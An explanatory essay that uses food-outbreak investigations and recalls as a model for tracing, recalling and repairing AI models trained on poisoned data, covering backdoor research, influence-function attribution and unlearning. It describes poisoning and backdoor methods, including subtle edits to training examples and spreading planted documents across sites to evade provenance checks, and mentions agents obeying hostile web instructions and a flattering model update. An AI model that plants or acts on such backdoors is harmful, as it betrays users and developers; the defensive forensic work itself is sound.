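Investigators identified the source of the outbreak by studying two groups of restaurant customers in Texas. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) describes how they collected the restaurants' recipes and asked customers about every item on the menu. At the first restaurant, 96% of the patients had eaten the red salsa, compared with 28% of the healthy diners. The salsa contained both raw tomatoes and raw jalapeños, so either could have been the source. When the team analysed the two ingredients together, the odds ratio for tomatoes fell to 1.0, meaning no link, while for jalapeños it was 25. Customers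 of the second restaurant group had also fallen ill, although it made a similar salsa with canned tomatoes.

In July the FDA found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño from a Texas importer. It later found the strain on serrano peppers and in irrigation water at a Mexican farm. The agency lifted the tomato warning on 17 July, 40 days after extending it nationwide. *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011) reports a final count of 1,500 cases, including two deaths.

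Investigators also learned not to rely on memory. A July study found that there had been a raw jalapeño in 63% of households with a patient, compared with 40% of other households. When investigators instead asked people what they had eaten, they found no link with peppers.

### Cucumbers before sprouts, 2011

A laboratory result misled officials in Germany during an outbreak of a rare strain of E. coli that began in early May 2011. *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks* reports 3,842 cases, including 855 with a severe complication that can destroy the kidneys, and 53 deaths.

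On 25 May, federal agencies warned people not to eat cucumbers, leaf lettuce or tomatoes. A day later, laboratories detected toxin-producing E. coli on Spanish cucumbers, according to *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak*. Hamburg's health senator announced the finding at a press conference, but further tests showed that this E. coli was not the strain making people ill.

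On 5 June, interviews pointed to sprouts. *A Review on the Rising Prevalence of International Standards* describes how investigators then traced deliveries and linked every cluster of cases with enough information to one German sprout producer. A separate cluster in France narrowed the search further. The French patients had no connection with the German producer, but investigators traced both the French and German cases to the same lot of fenugreek seed, which had come from Egypt in 2009 (*Outbreaks of virulent diarrheagenic Escherichia coli*).

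No sample of the seed ever tested positive, and other lots from the same exporter may also have carried the strain. The European Commission still ordered a recall of the suspect seed on 6 July and banned imports of certain Egyptian seeds, according to BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment. The evidence against the seed came from records that converged on it, rather than from a positive test like the one that had implicated the cucumbers.

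### Lettuce, 2026

The most recent large traceback in the United States involved Cyclospora, a parasite that causes weeks of diarrhoea. The dates below come from CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) and ABC News' *FDA finds potential source of cyclosporiasis outbreak linked to lettuce* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
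| 14 June | First illness that CDC links to the outbreak |
| 16 July | FDA reports that records converge on one supplier of Mexican iceberg lettuce to Taco Bell restaurants, without naming it |
| 17 July | FDA names Taylor Farms de Mexico, which recalls all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico |
| 18 July | FDA reports a positive test on a lettuce sample taken at the border |
| 19 July | FDA withdraws that result as a false positive |
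| 11 September | CDC declares the outbreak over, with 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states, 570 people in hospital and two deaths |
| 2 October | FDA reports the parasite in wastewater at the processing plant and in a grower's drainage ditch, and closes its investigation |

The 12,883 cases are only those that CDC linked to this lettuce. CDC's *Cyclospora Case Data* (2026) gives a total of 20,996 confirmed infections acquired in the United States from all sources between May and August. The corresponding total for 2025 was 1,180.

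The FDA named the company on the basis of interviews and shipping records, without a positive test. In the interviews, 90% of 190 patients who had eaten at Taco Bell reported eating iceberg lettuce, and the shipping records led from the affected restaurants to one processor. Other Taco Bell restaurants in the same states bought their lettuce elsewhere, which made the pattern more informative. The false positive embarrassed the agency, and Taylor Farms said that the FDA had apologised, according to Axios' *Cyclospora investigation still points to recalled lettuce, FDA says* (2026). But withdrawing the result did not weaken the original case. Stephen Ostroff, a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, told Fortune (2026) that a lack of positive tests does not clear a supplier, especially for lettuce, which is usually gone by the time anyone investigates.

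By late August, genetic tests had shown that the parasites from different patients were related. The October samples showed that the parasite was present where workers grew and processed the lettuce, but the FDA could not determine how it got onto the leaves. Beach (2026) reported in *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation* that the agency was also still comparing those samples with the patients' parasites. The evidence for which processor was involved is therefore much stronger than the evidence for which farm was.

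At the outbreak's peak, before the recall, more than 1,000 people a day were falling ill. If the FDA had waited for a positive sample from the company's premises, it would not have acted until after the outbreak had ended.

### Reproducing the fault and finding the training stage

Investigators can give a model the same input thousands of times, an advantage over food investigators, who can't feed patients the same meal again. This requires a log of the exact input, the model's version, its settings, any hidden instructions from the developer, and anything the model read from websites or tools. Without the log, investigators have to rely on what a user remembers, much as the CDC relied on what people remembered about salsa.

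An investigator has to repeat each test because a model's output is partly random. If a trigger produces the harmful behaviour once in a thousand attempts, the investigator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The investigator should also run similar inputs without the suspected trigger, and the same inputs on other models. These comparisons serve as controls, as the healthy diners did in the Texas study.

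At this point, some apparent contamination will turn out to have another cause. An agent may have obeyed hostile instructions on a web page it read during the task, in which case its training data may not be the cause. A developer may also have changed the agent's hidden instructions the day before.

If the fault is in the weights, saved checkpoints can show when it appeared. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints. The investigator tests the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten rounds are enough, provided the behaviour persists once it appears. The training record then shows which lots the model was trained on between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one. If the weights changed when there was no training, somebody probably edited them directly.

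A behaviour may first become visible well after the training stage that caused it. In the OLMo 3 experiments described earlier, the researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, but the model could do the harm only after it learned to use a command line as an agent in a later stage. An investigator who stopped at the first visibly bad checkpoint would have blamed whoever supplied the clean data for that later stage. To avoid this mistake, the investigator can repeat the later training from the earlier checkpoint with different clean data. If the harmful behaviour returns, its cause was already in the earlier checkpoint.

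### Finding the documents

Searching the training data for the trigger or for phrases from the harmful output is the least computationally demanding way to find suspect documents. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool that compares a model's output with its entire training data, trillions of tokens, and shows exact matches within seconds. It works only for models whose training data the institute holds. A match shows where a phrase occurs, but the phrase may appear in thousands of harmless documents as well as the one from which the model learned to misuse it. Exact search also misses a poisoned page if a developer paraphrased or translated it before training.

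Estimating which documents caused the behaviour is harder. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for each of a billion documents would be too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang applied this old statistical technique to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

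Let θ stand for the model's weights, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training document z, a number that is high when the model predicts the document badly. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour under investigation, such as the log-probability of the harmful answer. If training had given z slightly more weight, the finished weights would have been slightly different, and so would f. The influence of z on the behaviour is approximately

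I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so learning from z pushes the weights the opposite way. The gradient ∇f(θ) is the direction that makes the harmful answer more probable. If the push from z points the same way as ∇f(θ), the score is positive and the document is a suspected source of the behaviour. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the finished weights. It corrects the score because the same push moves the weights far in some directions and hardly at all in others.

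For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have more than 10²¹ entries, too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used a compressed approximation to apply the method to a model of that size. One weakness they found was that a text's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the question.

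Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on all of them once, so investigators usually score only a shortlist. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google searched a pretraining collection of 160 billion tokens without a shortlist, for a model with eight billion parameters. Their gradient method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated a fact. An investigator needs both methods, since the document that looks most relevant may not be the one that caused the harmful behaviour.

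### How accurate is the attribution?

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues built the first well-known system for tracing a poisoning attack after it had succeeded, in *Poison Forensics* (2022). They grouped training examples by their effect on the model's weights, made the model approximately forget one group, and checked whether the attack still worked. If it did, they set that group aside as harmless and divided the remaining examples again, until only suspected examples were left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found almost 97% of the poisoned ones.

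Those figures do not carry over to a web crawl, where poisoned documents are much rarer. A method that finds 97% of 250 poisoned documents in a billion, and wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000, would correctly flag about 242 documents and wrongly flag about 100,000. Fewer than one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned. For 98% of them to be poisoned, the method could wrongly flag no more than about five documents in the billion. A court or regulator that hears an accuracy figure should therefore ask what share of the test data was poisoned.

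Later methods have produced better estimates. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported that older methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the results of removing the data and retraining. Its own predictions matched the real results almost perfectly, including for the fine-tuning of a language model with about two billion parameters, because the method works backwards through the whole training run instead of approximating from the finished weights. Tracing each new behaviour takes at least as much computing as the run itself, and the developer must be able to replay the run exactly, with the same data in the same order. This is feasible for fine-tuning but, for now, hardly for pretraining a large commercial model.

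Researchers planted the faults in most of these tests, but *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied one that had arisen by accident. OLMo 2, an open model, had learned to comply with dangerous requests if the user added a harmless instruction about formatting. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on those requests with its activity on the examples from one stage of its later training, and ranked the examples by similarity. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the bad behaviour by 63%. Reversing their labels instead, so that the model learned to prefer the other answer, reduced it by 78%. The method outperformed the gradient-based alternative at less than a tenth of the cost. Removing the examples might be enough for a repair, but over a third of the behaviour remained, so it may also have had another source.

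Retraining provides the strongest evidence in this work because it tests whether the suspect documents can cause the fault, rather than only giving them a score. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents affected models of every size tested, so an investigator could add the suspect documents to clean data and train a small model instead of the full one. If the trigger then works, the documents can cause the fault. A negative result is weaker evidence, since a small model may be unable to learn a complicated behaviour.

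Removing documents one at a time can mislead an investigator. If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor, 249 would almost certainly do so too, so each document can appear to have made no difference. The investigator has to test them as a group. The same problem affects liability, because a supplier of ten of the documents could truthfully say that the attack would have worked without them.

### Matching documents to suppliers

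The investigator then uses provenance records to check whether the suspect documents share a common source, as the FDA did. Documents flagged by mistake should come from many unrelated sources. If 60 of the suspect documents come from one small site that supplied only a few hundred documents to the dataset, the cluster is unlikely to be chance. An attacker who put one document on each of 250 sites would defeat this check, unless the sites share an owner or their pages changed in the same week.

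Comparing models can narrow the search further. If two developers report the same unusual trigger and their training data have only one lot in common, that lot is the most likely source, like the fenugreek seed that connected the French and German patients. A third model that trained on the lot without learning the trigger would weaken the case, though its developer may have filtered out the bad documents. For these comparisons, developers need to share lot codes or hashes with an investigator, but not the data itself.

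The records can also be incomplete. After a salmonella outbreak in 2016, investigators traced the peppers served at three restaurants and found that two shared a supplier. The third may also have received contaminated peppers, but investigators could not confirm this because the companies involved had kept incomplete records, according to *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Anatum Infections Linked to Imported Hot Peppers*. A data investigator could face the same uncertainty if each step had a range of possible lot codes.

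### Where tracing fails

**Missing data.** When health officials reached the Texas restaurants, no food from the relevant days was left to test. A developer that fine-tunes someone else's published weights has the same problem from the start, because it never had the pretraining data. It can clear its own suppliers by showing that the fault was already in the weights it received, but it needs the original developer's help to trace the fault further. User conversations may have been deleted to comply with a privacy rule. The images an index points to may also have changed, though an investigator with a stored hash of the original could recognise a copy that someone else saved.

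Attribution can identify the documents behind a harmful behaviour, but those documents may carry the wrong name. Old records may still list a lapsed domain under its former owner, and an attacker can post from a stolen account or copy an innocent curator's format and style. *Infusion* (2026) describes an attack that uses influence functions, normally used for attribution, to calculate small edits to existing training examples that push a model towards a chosen behaviour. In one test on a set of 45,000 pictures, subtle changes to 100 of them could work about as well as adding a few openly bad examples. An investigator who found those pictures would see ordinary images from their usual contributors. Comparing them with earlier copies or hashes would reveal the edits, but only if someone had kept those records.

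**Traits that pass through unrelated data.** In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

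The researchers then repeated the experiment with a teacher they had made broadly harmful by training it on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. Neither human readers nor other AI models could reliably detect the traits in the numbers.

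Searching for particular words would not help here, and there may be no single document to blame, because the trait is spread thinly through thousands of harmless-looking ones. One useful limit is that the effect generally appeared only if teacher and student had started from the same weights, or nearly so. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically. If the two models share a starting point, a small enough step of training on the teacher's output, whatever the subject, can't move the student away from the teacher's behaviour. Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that most of the transfer depended on a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually stopped the transfer.

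An investigator who suspects this route therefore needs to know which model wrote the data and what weights it started from. If that model comes from a family unrelated to the affected model, the investigator can largely rule the route out. If both come from the same family, the next step is to test the model that wrote the data for the trait. Neither step is possible if the provenance field records only "synthetic".

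### How sure is sure enough?

How certain an investigator needs to be depends on what they want to do. Let p be the probability that a suspicion is correct, B the harm that acting on it would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would cause if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C). If a correct warning would prevent nine times as much harm as a false one would cause, any probability above 10% is enough. If a false accusation would cause three times as much harm as a correct one would prevent, the investigator should be more than 75% sure. Nobody can measure these harms and probabilities precisely, but a single standard for every decision would be a mistake because the harms differ from one decision to another.

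| Decision | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a model's users | A second person can reproduce the dangerous behaviour | Users restrict or lose a service for a time |
| Suspend a data lot | Confirmed harmful documents in the lot, or several faulty models that have it in common | Developers do without some data for a time |
| Name a supplier in public | Documents, a retraining test and records from both buyer and seller all agree, and the supplier has had a chance to reply | Lost customers and reputation |
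| Support a damages claim | Evidence for each link between the supplier's conduct and the victim's loss | The wrong party pays and the right one doesn't |

Developers can warn users about a harmful behaviour before tracing its source. If a coding agent runs an attacker's program whenever it reads a certain phrase, its users need to know immediately, and the search for the dataset that caused it can continue afterwards. The warning may have to leave out the exact phrase, because publishing it would show other attackers how to use the backdoor.

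Suspending a data lot does less harm than suspending a food lot. Tomatoes rot during an investigation, but a dataset that a regulator clears after a month is as good as before, although its seller may have lost a contract. A notice can also identify the lot by its code and hashes without naming anyone. On 16 July 2026, the FDA similarly described a single supplier of lettuce to Taco Bell without naming it, then named it the next day.

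Before naming a supplier, an investigator should consider how that supplier could be innocent. Its domain might have changed hands, an intruder might have used its account, or deduplication might have kept its copy of an article and deleted someone else's. The announcement should also distinguish between a party that introduced the material and one that merely passed it on. In Hamburg, the laboratory's finding about the cucumbers was correct but incomplete, and a comparison with the patients' strain would have prevented the mistake. With training data, the investigator should likewise show that the suspect documents produce this particular fault, not just that they look malicious.

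To win damages, a claimant must usually show that the model's behaviour caused the loss, that the contamination caused the behaviour, and that the defendant was responsible for the contamination, unless the law presumes one of these links. The ordinary standard in an American civil case is that a fact is more likely than not. If each link is 80% probable and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 51%. Courts generally consider each element separately, so the claimant could win comfortably even though the claim as a whole is barely more likely than not. Expert witnesses should therefore report the error rate of their attribution method and the results of any retraining test, not just a ranked list of suspected sources.

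### What a wrong accusation costs

In its 2008 tomato warning, the FDA listed South Carolina among seven states whose crops it did not suspect, but news reports left this out. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower, calculated that the warning had reduced the value of its crop by $15,036,293.95, and it sued the government for negligence. It lost. In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America*, Judge Wilkinson (2016) held that the law leaves such warnings to the FDA's discretion and protects the agency from suit even if it abuses that discretion. Other growers also lost when they argued that the government had in effect taken their property and owed them compensation (Justia, *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, 2015).

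German law treated general and specific accusations differently. A district court dismissed vegetable growers' claims over the federal warning about cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce, BfR reports. But the Spanish cooperative Frunet, whose cucumbers Hamburg had wrongly linked to the outbreak, won its case against the city in 2015. It had asked for €2.3 million, according to Food Safety News (2015). The city announced an appeal but settled with Frunet and another Spanish company before the hearing, HortiDaily reported. The Seaside Gazette (2017), a local newspaper in Spain, reported payments of between €400,000 and €700,000 to each company. The EU had meanwhile paid European vegetable producers €227 million for produce withdrawn during the outbreak, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011).

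The American approach protects investigators who act quickly, but anyone they wrongly accuse bears the whole loss. The threat of liability in Hamburg gives officials a reason to check before they name a company, though it could make them hesitate when people are dying. For data, a reasonable compromise would be to protect officials who issue warnings in good faith and to compensate wrongly named suppliers from public funds or an industry levy. Volunteer curators would probably need compensation most, since one false accusation could end a project that has no income and no lawyers.

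An attacker or competitor could also plant a few harmful documents in a supplier's open dataset and then report them, or report a backdoor that doesn't exist. A regulator should therefore ask for the input, the model version and the hashes before it acts on a report against a named supplier. If the accusation turns out to be false, the regulator should publish a correction as prominently as the original notice.

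## Recalling contaminated datasets and the models trained on them

Once investigators have confirmed that a lot is contaminated, everyone who holds it has to stop using it. Food companies handle this through a recall, withdrawing a product they have already supplied and telling its holders what to do. Data are harder to recall in one respect. A model trained on a contaminated dataset can keep the fault after every copy of the dataset is gone, so a data recall has to cover the models too.

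### How a food recall works

A food recall may start with a positive laboratory test, a cluster of illnesses or a company's discovery of a problem in its own plant. In the United States, the company normally decides whether to recall the product. The FDA may tell the company that a product breaks the law and discuss a recall, but the recall still counts as voluntary if the company then agrees to it. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) describes the steps that follow.

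A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard, and the agency assigns the recall to one of three classes. Class I means the food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II means it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is only a remote possibility. Class III means it breaks the law but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The FDA also reviews the company's recall plan, including how the company will notify customers and how far down the supply chain the recall will go.

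The scope of a recall depends on lot records, since a company that can't tell its lots apart has to recall all of them. EU law presumes that if one item in a lot is unsafe, the whole lot is unsafe, unless a detailed assessment shows otherwise.

The company then notifies its direct customers, who notify theirs, and each removes the product. FDA staff or their state partners visit, call or write to customers to check whether they received the notice and acted on it. At the strictest level, they contact every customer. The FDA also asks the company for progress reports, usually every two to four weeks, but it can't compel the company to send them.

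Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order recalls of most foods, but the power seems to work mainly as a threat. Before ordering a recall, the agency must find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated, or that its label omits a major allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must also give the company a chance to act voluntarily and offer it an informal hearing. By August 2016 the FDA had begun this process only twice. In one of those cases, USPlabs, which sold a dietary supplement with an ingredient of unproven safety, agreed to a recall three days after the FDA's letter arrived. The agency issued its first recall order in 2018, for kratom products contaminated with salmonella.

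Under Article 19 of the EU's Regulation 178/2002, a food business with reason to believe that food it has supplied is unsafe must immediately begin to withdraw it and inform the authorities, without waiting for an official request. If the food may have reached consumers, the business must tell them why it is withdrawing the food, and must recall it if other measures would not protect their health. Distributors and shops must help. The European approach suits data better, because a curator or developer will often know about contamination before any official does, and should have to act then.

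### Slow recalls, and formula left on the shelves

The inspector general examined 30 voluntary recalls from 2012 to 2015, 23 of them in Class I. Half of the companies took at least 29 days to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard, and the average was 57 days. A seller of smoked salmon acted four days after the FDA told it about listeria. The maker of a bodybuilding supplement disputed the FDA's view of the law, took 303 days, and gave out free samples for most of that time. The inspector general picked these cases partly because they looked slow, and the FDA considered all 30 among its most complex, so the figures don't represent ordinary recalls.

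The FDA caused some of the delay itself. Its scientists are supposed to finish a hazard evaluation within two working days of receiving the necessary information. For the 14 recalls that needed a new evaluation, the median completion time was 27 working days after the agency learned that a recall was planned or under way. Staff also disagreed about what a "reasonable probability" of serious harm meant, and some thought they needed "water tight" evidence. In one case, the FDA knew about salmonella in nut butter for 161 days before the company agreed to a recall, and at least 14 people fell ill.

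Announcing a recall quickly doesn't guarantee that the product disappears. On 8 November 2025, during an outbreak of infant botulism, the American company ByHeart recalled some of its infant formula, and three days later it recalled the rest. *FDA sends warning to major retailers including Target, Walmart* (Yu and Benadjaoud, 2025) reports at least 51 linked cases. Inspectors made over 4,000 checks on shops and, according to the FDA, found the formula still on shelves at more than 175 locations in 36 states, in one case for over three weeks. *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that state and local officials made more than 3,500 of the checks.

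The FDA sent warning letters to Albertsons, Kroger, Target and Walmart. Its letter to Target, quoted in *Is ByHeart Formula still on Store Shelves?* by the food-poisoning lawyer Bill Marler, describes an Arkansas store offering ByHeart formula at a $2 discount twelve days after the first recall. Target had received the recall notice, so the failure occurred between its head office and the store's shelves.

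A dataset host can block a file for every user with one instruction and has no physical stock to remove. But the block applies only to that file, so copies under other names and datasets that contain part of the recalled one stay available unless someone finds and blocks them too.

### The LAION-5B recall

The nearest thing to a full recall of training data came in 2023, when the curator of LAION-5B, an index of image links, withdrew it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, had found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances and validated about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. The validated links were 1,008 of the dataset's 5.8 billion.

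LAION, the non-profit that curates the dataset, took it offline on 19 December 2023, along with all the derived datasets it knew of and could reach. LAION (2023) wrote in its notice that, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it regarded the material as data that people were legally required to delete immediately. It urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links.

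LAION (2024) complained that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication. Thiel told Tech Policy Press, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the project had begun around September. LAION argues that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner, and security researchers do usually warn the maker of a flawed product first. But a curator warned privately could quietly correct its own copy and never tell the people who had downloaded the old one. A short fixed period between the private warning and the public notice would deal with both problems.

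The cleaning took eight months. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave LAION more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel supplied others. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues warned that outsiders could tamper with the dataset. This let its staff remove suspect links without opening any images. They removed 2,236 links, although many of these probably no longer worked by then.

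On 30 August 2024 LAION released two versions of its cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. The less strict version leaves out about 65 million items that an automatic filter had rated as very probably unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. Removing so many items also helped with the recall, because someone who held the old dataset could compare it with the new one and delete whatever was missing without learning which links led to illegal images. About one in 29,000 did. LAION calls the others neutral, but its filter had flagged them as suspicious, so the list of removed links might still interest an offender. A curator who copies this method should also delete some links chosen at random.

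The hash lists cover only material the two organisations knew about by July 2024, and an exact hash doesn't match an altered picture. LAION also had no list of who had downloaded LAION-5B. When it released the new version, it was still urging laboratories that used the old one to switch.

Models trained on the dataset stayed in circulation much longer. The Stanford report had recommended that developers stop distributing such models where feasible. Google had used LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). An older version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for making explicit images, remained on Hugging Face until late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers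 say* reports that the company Runway removed it days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called this a planned retirement of unmaintained models. An unaffiliated group has since put a copy on the same site.

### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

LAION explained the problem and offered a replacement, but many curators have simply taken the dataset's page down. In their 2021 paper *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan followed Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC, a collection of video of people on a university campus. The creators of both datasets had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy.

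The researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or anything derived from them. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives, its images from five derived datasets, and models trained on them from 20 code repositories. These are minimum figures, because the team knew of no systematic way to find every derivative and mostly did not look beyond published research. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* reports a separate count by the same team, which found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal.

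Some users may not have known that anything was wrong with the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website contained only filler text. The page for DukeMTMC returned an error. The MS-Celeb-1M terms of use, which prohibited redistributing the images, had disappeared with the page. Peng and colleagues compare this with retracted scientific papers, which scientists keep citing partly because many copies carry no retraction notice. A curator who withdraws a dataset should therefore leave a permanent notice at the old address, stating the reason, the affected versions and their hashes.

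### Four ways to repair a model

The developer of a model trained on recalled data has several options, and the quick ones tend to leave the fault in place.

| Remedy | Time | Cost | Does it remove the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs and outputs | Hours or days | Low | No |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day, if the version is ready to run | Low, apart from lost improvements | Yes, if that version predates the contamination |
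| Unlearning | Minutes for a small model; longer with thorough tests | A small part of the cost of training | Sometimes |
| Retraining without the data | Weeks or months for a large model | Highest | Yes, if investigators have found all the contaminated data |

A filter can reject any request that contains the known trigger, or block the harmful response. It is the natural first step for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, but it does not change the model's weights. The filter may miss a second trigger if the attacker planted one, or variants of the first if the model also responds to them.

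Developers can return to an earlier version quickly if they have kept one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and switching back took about a day. That fault came from a recent change, but if contamination entered in pretraining, every version built on the same pretrained model may share it, so the developer has to test the older version for the trigger before relying on it. The older version may also lack later security fixes.

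### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should mean only this, and that the test should be whether the result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving particular answers. Rewording the question, training the model a little further or compressing its weights can bring those answers back. When a developer claims to have "unlearned" a dataset, a regulator should therefore ask what the developer compared the model with.

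The main attraction of unlearning is its speed. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports that gradient ascent took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor to remove the influence of about 1,000 poisoned examples from a text-summarising model. Gradient ascent adjusts the model's weights so that it gets worse at predicting those examples.

In the most careful test of such methods, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of an image classifier and a small language model, then tried eight unlearning methods. They made the task easy by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. No method removed every type of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

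In one experiment, 750 poisoned images out of 50,000 cut an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Retraining without them raised it to 89.2%. The best unlearning method, which continued training on the clean images, reached 87.7%, but it usually failed against attacks aimed at a particular target. Gradient ascent, another unlearning method, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. The poison also seems to push the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect, which would explain why more clean training often doesn't help. They checked both ideas only on much simpler models. They also found that most of the methods passed a standard privacy test for forgotten data but failed a more sensitive one, so an auditor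 who ran only the standard test would have approved models that were still contaminated.

Gradient ascent can redirect a backdoor instead of removing it, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Suppose a program sorts news articles into topics, and a trigger makes it answer "sport". Let p_t be the probability it gives to "sport" when the trigger is present, and p_k the probability it gives to another topic k. The loss is −log p_t, and its gradient with respect to the program's internal scores is p_t − 1 for "sport" and p_k for topic k. A step of size η that increases the loss therefore lowers the score for "sport" by η(1 − p_t) and raises the score for each other topic by ηp_k. The most probable of the other topics gets the largest increase, even if it is wrong. The trigger might now make the program answer "business",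 and a test that checked only for "sport" would miss this.

One repair method trains the model to give the same answer with and without the backdoor trigger. If p is the model's distribution of answers to the plain text and q is its distribution with the trigger added, the method reduces KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), which is zero only when the two match. If KL(p‖q) is no more than ε, the probability of any answer can change by at most √(ε/2). An ε of 0.02 would limit the change to ten percentage points. However, the developer has to know or reconstruct the trigger, and the method gives no guarantee for other triggers.

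Recent work on language models is more hopeful. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight planted backdoors each. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, 1% of which contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. This took about 84 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a large pretraining run. The training suppressed the targeted backdoor and sometimes others. In one model, removing a trigger that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence nearly always survived training aimed at a different trigger. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect on the backdoors.

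Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's unknown ones. The surviving backdoors show why nobody should accept this precaution as proof that a model is clean. A developer that relies on unlearning after a recall should have to test the known trigger and variants of it, look for new behaviours that the trigger might cause, and repeat the tests after a little further training.

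### What retraining can miss

Researchers judge unlearning methods against retraining without the contaminated data. Retraining a large model costs most of what the original training did, although saved checkpoints can reduce the cost. If the contaminated lot entered when pretraining was four fifths complete, the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved at that point and repeat only the last fifth and the later training stages.

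Whether retraining works also depends on how much of the contamination investigators have found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of the training data and found that retraining did not remove the effect when only 80% of the manipulated examples were known. The examples that remain may be enough to cause the effect. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents worked in every model they tested, so if an attacker planted 2,000 and investigators found 1,600, the remaining 400 would still exceed that number. The presumption in EU food law that a whole lot is unsafe would help here, because a developer that drops the entire suspect lot also drops the planted documents that investigators missed in it.

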